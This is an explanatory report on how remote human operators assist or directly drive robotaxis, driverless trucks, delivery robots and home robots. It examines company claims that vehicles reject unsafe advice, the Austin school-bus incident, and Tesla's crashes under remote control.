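# Remote human takeover as a fallback for deployed AI agents: reliability claims and training data

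## How a remote person takes over from an AI agent

Many machines and programs that work mostly on their own have a person on call to help. When a driverless taxi cannot interpret a construction site, it can contact an operations centre, where someone looks through its cameras and indicates which lane is open. When a delivery robot gets stuck at a kerb, someone at a desk miles away can steer it free with a game controller.

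An AI agent observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out over many steps without a person approving each one. Its surroundings may be physical, such as a street or a kitchen, or digital, such as web pages, files and forms. The agent's policy is the learned program that maps what it observes to what it does. A remote operator is a person away from the agent who helps it during a live task, usually in an edge case, a rare situation for which its training or rules did not prepare it. A human fallback is an arrangement in which remote operators complete or unblock tasks that the agent cannot finish alone. A hybrid system is the agent, its remote operators and the link between them, judged as a whole. Customers see only the hybrid system's performance. For example, a parcel may arrive after three interventions even though the policy alone would have failed to deliver it.

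Much of the public record on these arrangements dates from early 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent self-driving companies a list of questions. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the answers from Aurora, a driverless-truck company. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also replied by letter. All seven describe their own systems, and nobody outside the companies has checked most of what they wrote.

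### Levels of help

The lightest kind of remote help is monitoring. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) lists it as a separate category, with very limited means of intervening. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of other jobs, because a person can monitor well only when they know what they are looking for. At Serve Robotics, trained operators monitor the company's fleet of pavement delivery robots. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its staff monitor no vehicles and respond only to requests.

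One level up, the operator answers a question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an odd arrangement, where the vehicle sends a query and a person confirms which lane the cones close. The answer can be just a yes, as when May Mobility's operators approve a proposed manoeuvre that falls outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

Suggesting a route or a next step takes more judgement. The operator might draw a path around an obstacle or, in Motional's example, recommend two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pickup zone. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) describes a looser variant in which the person marks out a corridor and the vehicle computes a collision-free path inside it. For a software agent, the equivalent is a hint about which form to fill in next.

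In shared control, the person and the machine both control the agent's movement. Bogdoll and colleagues describe Voyage, a self-driving company whose operators could steer and brake from a remote workstation while a separate system limited the speed or stopped the car to prevent a collision. In full teleoperation, the operator directly controls the agent's movements or inputs. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* shows a Serve operator doing this with a gaming controller and several camera feeds. The takeover is the moment control passes to the person, and the handback is its return to the agent.

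When none of this works, the company sends someone to the site. Waymo has roadside staff who retrieve a vehicle by hand, and Motional keeps field staff nearby for the same purpose.

Some kinds of help, such as remotely honking the horn, ordering a safe stop or releasing a waiting vehicle, don't fit neatly into any of these levels because the person is neither advising nor driving. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that calls such actions "remote intervention".

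### Remote assistance and remote driving

The most important distinction in this range is between teleoperation and remote assistance, in which the operator supplies information, a confirmation or a suggested route and the agent still carries out the action. For road vehicles, the standard wording is in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Its definitions rest on the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person elsewhere when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle's own system performs the whole driving task throughout. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of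 that task, or of the response to a failure, by a remote driver. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because some writers use it only for direct control and others use it for any remote help.

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the SAE committee describes a vehicle that is stuck behind a double-parked car and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the opposing lane. A remote person could drive it past using cameras and a joystick, or send it instructions to make the pass on its own. In the version printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the joystick makes the vehicle Level 3, meaning that its automation depends on a person to take over, and the instructions make it Level 4, meaning that it can reach a safe stop unaided. Bogdoll and colleagues read the standard differently and place remote driving at Levels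 1 and 2. *J3016* itself includes an example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that a remote driver brings back to its yard after a breakdown. The distinction between driving a vehicle remotely and sending it instructions is therefore clearer than the automation level that each implies.

Whether a remote operator is assisting or driving depends on where their input enters the driving software, so an outsider can't tell by looking at the operator's desk. Shi and colleagues divide this software into three stages: sensing the scene, planning a movement, and acting on the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the acting stage. An operator could turn a steering wheel and still be assisting, if the software interprets the turn as "go around that object" and works out the movement itself.

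Advice from a remote person can still cause harm. In one of SAE International's two examples of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object too large to drive over, and a person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Shi and colleagues warn that in such cases, once a person has declared an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They would therefore require the operator to keep watching until the vehicle is back within its design limits. Motional says that its vehicles will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the operator suggests. This protects against some human mistakes, but a vehicle that rejects every suggestion that conflicts with its sensors cannot get past its own false alarms.

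National definitions can differ from those in *J3016*. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance and counts a person as remote only when the vehicle is out of sight. Under *J3016*, a "remote driver" may be sitting in the back seat, holding down a key fob button while the car parks.

### One intervention, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is carrying lunch along a pavement that builders fenced off from wall to kerb that morning.

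The robot first has to detect that it needs help. Its planner finds no gap wide enough, or a timer runs out without progress, and the software marks the task as blocked. But a robot whose sensors wrongly show free space ahead won't request help. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago drove through the glass of a bus shelter. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the company's chief executive attributed the crash to three sensors failing at once. Robots can also make needless requests, which take up operators' time. Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

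Our robot notices the fence, stops and sends a request with its position, its camera images and, in some designs, a proposed plan. If the mobile connection is dead, it can't send the request. Nuro and Motional program their vehicles to reach a safe state by themselves when the link fails, but a pavement robot stands there until the signal returns or a passer-by rings the company.

The request now waits in a queue. Waymo's software matches each request to a free person who holds the certification for that type of problem, and Tesla's operators can connect only to vehicles that the software assigns to them. Requests can bunch together, because one storm or street closure can block many robots within minutes. Zoox says it watches how busy its operators are and, when it has too few, calls in more, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

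The robot then compresses its video and sends it over the network to the operator's desk, where software decompresses it. The operator always sees a slightly old picture. May Mobility reports a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro reports a few hundred milliseconds. The video may also be blurred or miss an angle the operator needs.

The operator has to work out the scene without having seen how the robot got there. Waymo's staff can therefore rewind the video and compare it with a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected. Even when the fallback works as designed, the operator can misread the scene and choose the wrong path. Two days after the Serve crash, a robot from Coco Robotics hit another Chicago bus shelter. The company said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had tried to get around a post by going through the shelter.

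Suppose our operator spots a dropped kerb and a temporary walkway in the road. Under remote assistance, she draws a path along the walkway, and the robot checks the path against its sensors before moving. This check is useful because the street can change while she is deciding. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the vehicle holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Under teleoperation, she takes over and drives the robot down the kerb. Her route no longer has to pass the robot's check, but if the connection drops halfway, the robot is left standing in the road.

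Once the robot is past the fence, the operator hands control back to it. Shi and colleagues note that while a person drives a vehicle, it can keep checking whether conditions allow it to drive itself again. If she hands back control too early, the robot runs into the end of the same fence and requests help again. A worse mistake is to disconnect because she thinks the robot has resumed when it is waiting for a command.

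Finally, the system logs the episode. Aurora starts recording when the operator opens the help tool and ties the session to that person's identity. May Mobility writes each proposal into the vehicle's log and records operators' screens, but does not keep the raw stream it sent them. If a log recorded the command but not the scene, investigators would have to guess what happened in a crash, and engineers would learn little from it.

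*Fallback Strategy*, from the humanoid robot maker Humanoid, describes the handoff as "seamless" and says the client experiences no disruption. It gives no timings, which would help readers assess that claim, given the number of steps between the fence and the walkway.

### When stopping is safe

Nearly every design relies on the agent being able to stop and wait. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, which *J3016* defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach it without human help. SAE International calls this response the "fallback", so a robotaxi's remote operators are a fallback only in the broader sense that they get the trip moving again. The industry's best practice, AVSC (2023), divides the roles in the same way, with the vehicle designed to bring itself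 to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its abilities and able to request remote assistance.

The standard allows the vehicle to leave the traffic lane, return to its depot or stop where it is. The "minimal" risk therefore depends on where it stops. Stopping is nearly harmless on a wide pavement or in a car park, but it is dangerous on a motorway, at a fire station's exit or on a railway line.

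On the evening of 15 January 2026, a passenger train destroyed a Coco delivery robot that had stopped on railway tracks in Miami. A bystander said that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes before the collision and that someone had already called the company (FOX 7 Austin, *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami*, 2026). Coco blamed a rare hardware failure and stressed that it monitors its robots (NDTV, *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*). If the hardware could not move, someone monitoring the robot remotely could not have moved it either, and only a person on the spot or a call to the railway would have helped. Nobody reported injuries. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board that he could imagine a far more severe collision.

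Companies plan for some of the bad places to stop. Aurora's trucks are designed to pull off the freeway if no operator responds. Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane to the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Software agents can also stop at a bad point. An agent that cancels one flight and halts before booking the next leaves the user worse off than if it had never started.

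### Origins and present use

Remote help is older than driverless cars. In 1989 the engineer Thomas Sheridan, quoted by Bogdoll and colleagues, described teleoperation as the "extension of a person's sensing and manipulation capability to a remote location", but acknowledged that most people used the word for direct and continuous control. He used "telerobotics" for the form in which a person supervises the robot, sending it goals, plans and orders from time to time. The robot carries out the task with its own sensing and intelligence and reports its progress and difficulties. His broader term, "supervisory control", covered any semi-autonomous system. It would include an operator drawing a path for a robotaxi to follow.

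Car makers and start-ups adopted both forms under their own names, such as Fleet Response at Waymo, Teleassist at Aurora and TeleGuidance at Zoox. SAE International first published its levels of automation in 2014 but did not define remote assistance and remote driving until the 2021 revision. That same year, Germany passed a law that created the role of "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. The supervisor can switch a vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre it has proposed.

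Most of the public evidence today comes from robotaxis, followed by driverless trucks. Delivery robot companies rely on people more openly. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described Coco's robots in Los Angeles and Chicago as remotely piloted. By spring 2026, Coco and Serve together had about 100 robots in Chicago. Makers of humanoid robots offer remote operators to warehouses and shops. Software agents also pass tasks to people, such as when a customer-service program transfers a chat to an employee.

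### What people disagree about

Most of the companies that wrote to Markey hold that a remote person should only advise. Aurora gives security as one reason, arguing that an intruder cannot drive its trucks remotely because they accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration. Other companies want direct control to be available. Tesla permits it at low speed as a last resort, and 1X sells a home robot that a person can operate remotely. The case for direct control is that some stuck machines need someone to move them, and waiting for a field crew carries its own risk.

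Markey and others who favour disclosure and regulation start from the lack of public information. When he asked companies how often their vehicles call for help, Aurora said the frequency varies, and Waymo and May Mobility declined to give figures, citing confidentiality.

A fourth position is that help is temporary. Each intervention produces a correction, which is a record of the person's actions. Engineers can train the policy on these corrections so that the help rate (the number of requests per mile, hour or task) falls over time. This view is compatible with any of the others. Motional, for example, rules out teleoperation altogether but counts the paths its operators have reviewed as potential training data.

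## The case for advice without control

Waymo, Aurora, Zoox and Nuro all hold that a remote operator should be able to inform a vehicle but never drive it. They argue that if the vehicle's own system steers, brakes and watches for obstacles throughout, it is still driving when the connection is lost. By contrast, a car steered remotely at 30 mph travels about 13 metres every second the link is down.

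The arrangement also protects against the operator's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suggested path in 1,000 is unsafe and that the vehicle fails to catch one unsafe path in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, only one suggestion in a million leads the vehicle into danger. The combination can be very safe even if neither the operator nor the software is close to perfect. The vehicle would also check paths suggested by an intruder using an operator's account, a protection Waymo cites when it describes its security.

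Zoox makes the broadest version of the claim. It wrote in its letter to Markey that even if an operator is looking at stale video, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Its operators therefore never have to respond in time to prevent a collision. Aurora has a similar safety requirement that a truck should be no less safe if nobody answers its request, for whatever reason.

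*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the companies' plan for a lost link as evidence against them. The report argues that a vehicle that pulls over when it cannot reach an operator depends on operators, and that the plan assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without help. The vehicle does depend on operators to finish its trip, but the companies claim only that it won't crash. The second point is more serious, because a vehicle on a railway crossing or in a motorway lane may need help to reach safety.

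### How Waymo's cars ask for and use advice

Waymo's cars send operators many kinds of request. For the simplest, an operator checks whether someone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Others are about the road, such as which lane a row of cones closes, and the hardest are for a path around an obstacle. Waymo says a car may send a request "even if the ADS (automated driving system) can confidently proceed". None of the requests is meant to help the car avoid an imminent collision, because an answer takes seconds to arrive.

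The operator's live exterior video and three-dimensional picture both come from the car, so the operator has no separate view of the street.

According to Waymo's 2024 explainer, an operator can influence the car's path in three ways. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the car to consider. Marking a lane as closed updates the car's information about the street, and its planner then looks for a route around the closure. A proposed path is more like a candidate plan, which the car can check against its sensor data before following it. An answer to a yes-or-no question works like the lane closure, giving the planner a fact it may need before it can produce a path to check.

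When Waymo describes how the car can refuse advice, it mostly discusses suggested paths. The car is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions", and it keeps checking a suggestion while following it. It can also wait, as in the demonstration with the cyclist, where it stayed still until the road was clear and then backed up to make space. The operator then suggested that it rejoin the road. Waymo says that it validates this behaviour in every software release, but it gave Markey no results and withheld the "specific system boundaries" as confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know how much weight the car gives a human's answer when its own detections conflict with it.

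In the only outside check so far, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of its centres. By Waymo's account, the auditors examined training, daily practice and cybersecurity, assessed whether the work counted as assistance or driving, and found that it followed industry best practice. The audit supports Waymo's statement that its operators don't drive. Waymo does not describe any test in which the auditors gave a car bad advice to see whether the car would reject it.

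### The Event Response Team

Waymo reserves the most complex work for its Event Response Team, made up of its most senior operators and working only from the United States. After a collision, the team talks to the rider and the police, gathers data for regulators and arranges towing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also lists coordination with emergency responders among the team's duties. An operator receives an alert to confirm a suspected collision, but the car is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms it.

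A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how advice without control can work. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between two cars near her school. She reported minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. NTSB does not say which team the agent belonged to, though the work matches Waymo's description of its Event Response Team. The agent had no part in the braking. This design leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car, so it offers no help when the car reacts too late.

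The team also has the one tool that comes close to control, which moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph. A specially trained member prompts the car to move forward a short distance at fixed steering angles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team can do so, and Waymo said that as of February 2026 the team had used the tool only in training.

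Waymo does not count this as remote driving. But the person decides when the car moves, and Waymo did not say who chooses the steering angle or whether the car can refuse. Under SAE International's definition, performing even part of the driving task in real time is remote driving, so the label depends on details Waymo has not given. At 2 mph the danger from a mistaken prompt is small, and leaving a car in a fast lane is clearly worse. But the tool exists because Waymo expects that advice will sometimes fail to move a car out of a dangerous place. Waymo currently has less occasion to use it, because California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after they drove into construction zones, and the company temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

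### Aurora, Zoox and Nuro

Aurora applies the principle more strictly than Waymo. When a truck encounters something like an unusual road closure, it sends what the company calls a trigger, and a specialist supplies context. Interiano, who answered Markey for Aurora, compares the specialist's job to that of the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers today. The truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Aurora describes no equivalent of the 2 mph prompt. The drawback is that nobody can move a truck remotely if it stops in a bad place and can find no safe way to act on the advice.

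Zoox gives its operators more insight into the vehicle's reasoning by showing them the actions the robotaxi plans to take as well as what it sees and hears, so they can notice when it is about to do the wrong thing. Nuro describes its safeguards as independent layers, so if one fails, another should still prevent harm. Its vehicles are designed to override any remote input that could create a risk. Nuro also reports 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, but that figure covers all its driving and is little evidence of whether the vehicles reject bad advice.

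Markey's report says every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the seven letters contain some version of that claim, while Tesla's instead describes limits on remote commands. Markey also asked each company about any crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, and the answers gave little information.

| Company | What it says about unsafe advice | Answer about crashes and near misses |
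|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck follows advice only if it can do so safely | Named none; repeated that specialists do not operate the truck |
| May Mobility | The vehicle must validate each suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it | Confidential; pointed to federal crash data |
| Motional | The vehicle will not proceed if it detects a safety risk | None |
| Nuro | The vehicle overrides inputs that could create a risk | No direct answer |
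| Tesla | Limits the speed and conditions of remote commands | No direct answer; cited trade secrets for some questions |
| Waymo | The car refuses unsafe path suggestions | Confidential |
| Zoox | The robotaxi ignores guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a risk | Pointed to public crash reports |

Markey asked companies whether advice had ever contributed to a crash or near miss, and only Motional gave a plain no. Aurora replied that advice is not control, which assumes what Markey was trying to find out.

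### A stopped school bus in Austin

The best public evidence on the claim comes from an incident five weeks before Waymo wrote to Markey. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), part of investigation HWY26FH007, describes the incident, drawing on video evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided road stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

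After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

NTSB has established that sequence provisionally but has not yet determined a probable cause. In September 2026 its page still carried the text of 3 March. Since that text, it has added another school bus incident, from 25 March, to the investigation (Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). When the investigation opened in January, Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

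NTSB reports that the car stopped, sent the operator a question and moved only after the answer, but it does not say that the answer made the car move. Markey's office goes further, writing that the car passed the bus "after relying on incorrect information" from the operator. That is the natural reading of the sequence, but an earlier series of school bus violations had a different cause. The software had sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and needing to move on, and Waymo had updated every affected car by mid-November. Investigators would need the car's internal logs to tell whether the operator's "No" or something else made the car move in January.

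Markey's office also asks whether the operator lacked a US driver's licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely on the known facts. The operator was in Michigan, and the operators whom Waymo allows to work without a US licence are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would not hide a stationary bus with its stop arms out. But the NTSB has not said what the operator could see, and a frozen or blurred image remains possible.

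According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic prompted the car to send its question. NTSB's page describes the two events together but doesn't state that one caused the other. If The Star is right, other drivers' lawbreaking weakened the car's correct decision to stop.

### Which advice a car can reject

The companies' usual examples involve advice that contradicts the sensors. An operator draws a path, the car detects a cyclist on it, and the car waits. This check works because the car has good evidence of its own. In Austin, the car had requested help to determine whether the signals were active, so it had no firm conclusion of its own to check the operator's answer against.

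Some simple arithmetic shows why the same car could reject one wrong answer and follow another. Let *p* be the car's estimate, before it asks, of the probability that the bus has active signals. Suppose that operators answer correctly 98 times in 100. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.02*p* / (0.02*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*)).

If the car's initial confidence is 99.9%, a "No" lowers it only to about 95%, and the car should stay where it is. If its initial confidence is 60%, the same answer lowers it to about 3%, and the car may well go. These figures are illustrative, and Waymo has not disclosed how its software combines the two sources. But any system that uses human answers has to behave somewhat like this, because an answer that could never change the car's decision would not be worth asking for. The car is therefore least able to reject bad advice when its own confidence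 is low, which is also when it most needs advice.

The formula also assumes that the person and the car make unrelated mistakes, as did the one-in-a-million figure at the start of this section, but their mistakes will often be related. The operator looks through the car's cameras, so if low sun washes out the red lights in the image, it affects both of them. The three-dimensional picture cannot help much, because a stop arm that the car failed to detect may be missing from it. Rewinding the video would help if the lights had been clearer a few seconds earlier.

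Waymo says its cars sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed, so the car in Austin may already have been fairly confident that the signals were active and asked only for confirmation. If so, it should have rejected the "No", but it gave the operator's answer more weight than its own correct perception. If it was unsure, it had little basis for rejecting any answer. Either way, if the answer did make the car move, Zoox's version of the promise would have failed here, because the car acted on guidance that conflicted with reality. Waymo's narrower statement about path suggestions still holds, but only because the operator never suggested a path.

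### The companies' reply

When NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He said human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. At least two dozen violations involved Waymo cars. The comparison is of little use unless we know how often each group met a stopped bus, and Peña gave only a national figure for Waymo of thousands of encounters a week. He spoke before NTSB published the operator's answer, so he did not address whether a car should have followed it.

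Waymo makes a better defence in its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on the earlier violations, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It points out that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. The same was presumably true on 12 January. If a child had stepped out, the car would still have been scanning for pedestrians, and an operator's "No" about the bus's signals would not have instructed the car to ignore her. The Austin case does not refute this advantage of advice over control.

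The advantage covers only some of what can go wrong. Drivers must stop for a school bus because a child can appear too suddenly for anyone to brake in time, as the girl in Santa Monica did. By the filing's own account, passing a stopped bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying put. The rule protects children before sensors can detect them, and a wrong answer from the remote human can remove that protection even when every sensor works normally.

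The companies also rely on training and discipline to keep wrong answers rare. Waymo says it withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, quoted a Waymo statement that the company had received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations measure the performance of the whole system, not how often operators answer wrongly or how often cars reject those answers.

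Two changes could make the design safer without giving anyone remote control. For questions where a wrong "No" is much worse than a wrong "Yes", the software could let one operator's answer keep the car stopped but require two to release it. It could also keep the car stopped until the bus moves off, regardless of the operators' answers. Both changes would cause delays, and the car would sometimes block a road behind a broken-down bus, but that seems acceptable on a school run.

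## The case for direct remote control

Advice helps an agent that lacks a fact or has to choose between actions it can already perform, but not one that lacks a skill. Telling a home robot to fold the left sleeve across the shirt is useless if its fingers can't pick up the sleeve. Cars have a similar problem. A car's planner may find no way to turn around in a narrow dead end, even after a person has confirmed that the road goes nowhere. A false alarm that the operator can't override may also hold up the car.

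If a machine stops and nobody can move it remotely, a person has to travel to it. Until they arrive, it may block a junction or a fire engine. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars and that driverless cars were towed after gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, then gave developers until the end of July to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews.

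Remote driving would have solved only part of this. An operator can steer only one car at a time, so clearing 1,600 of them would have been slow. Remote driving also needs a live connection and a vehicle that can still move, and the Coco robot on the Miami railway tracks apparently couldn't. The argument is much stronger for a single working car that is stuck in a bad place.

When a car is stopped in a live lane, remote driving only has to be safer than leaving it there for half an hour or having a field worker walk through traffic to reach it. It can be less safe than driving from the front seat. At walking pace, most operator mistakes will damage only a bumper.

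### Tesla's rule

Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Tesla lets its operators drive its cars remotely. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can first advise the car, change its destination or a point along its route, restart one of its systems, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. Direct control is the "final escalation maneuver", which operators may use only after everything else has failed. Tesla allows it so that an operator can promptly move a car out of a "compromising position".

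An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. (Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that the car must be stationary.) The car then limits its speed to 10 mph and also limits its acceleration. Before accepting any command, it checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems. The car's driving software has to grant the operator access, so a serious software fault could lock the operator out. Restarting the system first may avoid this problem.

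A car moving at 10 mph is going five times the 2 mph speed of Waymo's emergency prompt. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, it would hit something with 25 times the energy. It also covers about 4.5 metres every second, which matters when the operator's video is slightly delayed.

Voyage's remotely driven cars had a separate system that stopped them for obstacles, but Tesla's list of safeguards does not include one. Such a system would block some correct commands, because the operator may have taken over to get past a false alarm. Without one, however, the car's safety depends on what the operator can see through its cameras.

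### Five crashes under remote control

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Tesla kept its written descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026, when it released them all. Two described a remote operator driving the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reported a third in July, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays Electrek's later report of two more.

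| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped in a dead-end residential road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
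| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

The latest count is from 24 November, when *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, still found five such crashes among the 43 involving Tesla's robotaxis since July 2025. In data NHTSA had released a week earlier, Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* found four crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless two-seater, all below 5 mph in car parks or at narrow junctions. An operator might have been driving in such places, but Soha's account does not indicate that one was.

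In two of the five reports, Tesla did not mark the driver as remote, and the operator appears only in the written description, so a count based on the data fields alone would miss both reports. According to Motorhead, Tesla also reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, although a person was driving.

Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* reports that none of the five crashes injured anyone. The first two were still worrying. In July 2025 the operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb, where a pedestrian might have been standing. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers, so having a person in the car did not prevent either collision.

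The three later crashes happened at 2 mph or less and caused only property damage, which supports the argument that mistakes at very low speed do little harm. The low speeds may also mean that Tesla made its operators drive more slowly after January, but five crashes are too few to tell.

However, they weaken the case for a 10 mph limit. A car takes just under a minute to travel 50 metres at 2 mph and 11 seconds at 10 mph. The difference could matter on a railway crossing, but it hardly matters in a dead-end street or an alley. Tesla could set the default limit at 2 mph and allow 10 mph only when the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

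### The missing number of takeovers

Companies don't file crash reports about remote interventions that go well, so every intervention that appears in one ended in a collision, as Electrek observes. To judge the practice, we would need to know how many times operators took control in total, which Tesla has not disclosed.

If operators had taken control 500 times, five crashes would mean one for every 100 takeovers, a poor record for a manoeuvre meant to rescue cars. With 50,000 takeovers, the rate would be one in 10,000, and most of those crashes would be scrapes. The public record doesn't rule out either number of takeovers.

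Even with the total, a comparison with ordinary driving would be unfair to the operators, because they take over only where the software has already failed, often in tight spaces with obstacles on both sides. The fair comparison is with what would have happened to the same stuck cars if nobody had driven them remotely.

Motorhead contrasts Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include none in which a remote person was driving. But neither company lets its remote operators drive, so the count would be zero whether or not their approach was safer. When remote advice fails, the more likely result is a stranded car or a wrong answer like the one in Austin, either of which may not involve a crash. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that they are not adjusted for fleet size or miles driven and cannot be used to compare manufacturers.

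Tesla's letter to Markey gives no figures for takeovers or delays. It also omits the fence crash and the barricade crash, although both had happened by its date, 26 March 2026. According to Futurism, Markey called the refusal to give takeover numbers "especially concerning" because Tesla's operators are allowed to drive. His concern is reasonable, because a company that asks the public to accept remote driving as a rare last resort should be able to show that it is rare.

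### An operator in the home

In a home, the case for direct control rests mostly on the robot's lack of skill. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot, NEO, in October 2025, it said NEO would start by doing simple jobs on its own, such as opening a door, fetching an object or turning off the lights. For chores beyond NEO's abilities, 1X offered Expert Mode, in which the owner books a session and a company operator controls the robot remotely, looking through its cameras. 1X made these promises before the first deliveries, so they don't establish how much a delivered NEO does alone.

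Expert Mode differs from Tesla's arrangement in who starts the session. Tesla's car or its rider can request help when something has gone wrong. NEO's operator works by appointment and, according to 1X, cannot take over without the owner's approval. This arrangement suits planned chores such as laundry, but it is less useful if the robot drops a pan on a hot stove while its owner is at work, because the owner would need to have given permission in advance.

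1X described three further protections. Lights on the robot show when a person is operating it, software can blur the people in the operator's view, and the owner can mark areas of the home that the robot must not enter.

Each of these measures protects against something different, and each has gaps. The lights inform people in the room only if they know what the lights mean, and a visitor may not. Blurring can hide a face but leave a letter or a box of medicine on the table readable. It also removes detail the operator might need, such as a child reaching towards the robot's hand. If the robot is barred from the bedroom, its camera can still show the bedroom through an open door unless the software masks that part of the picture.

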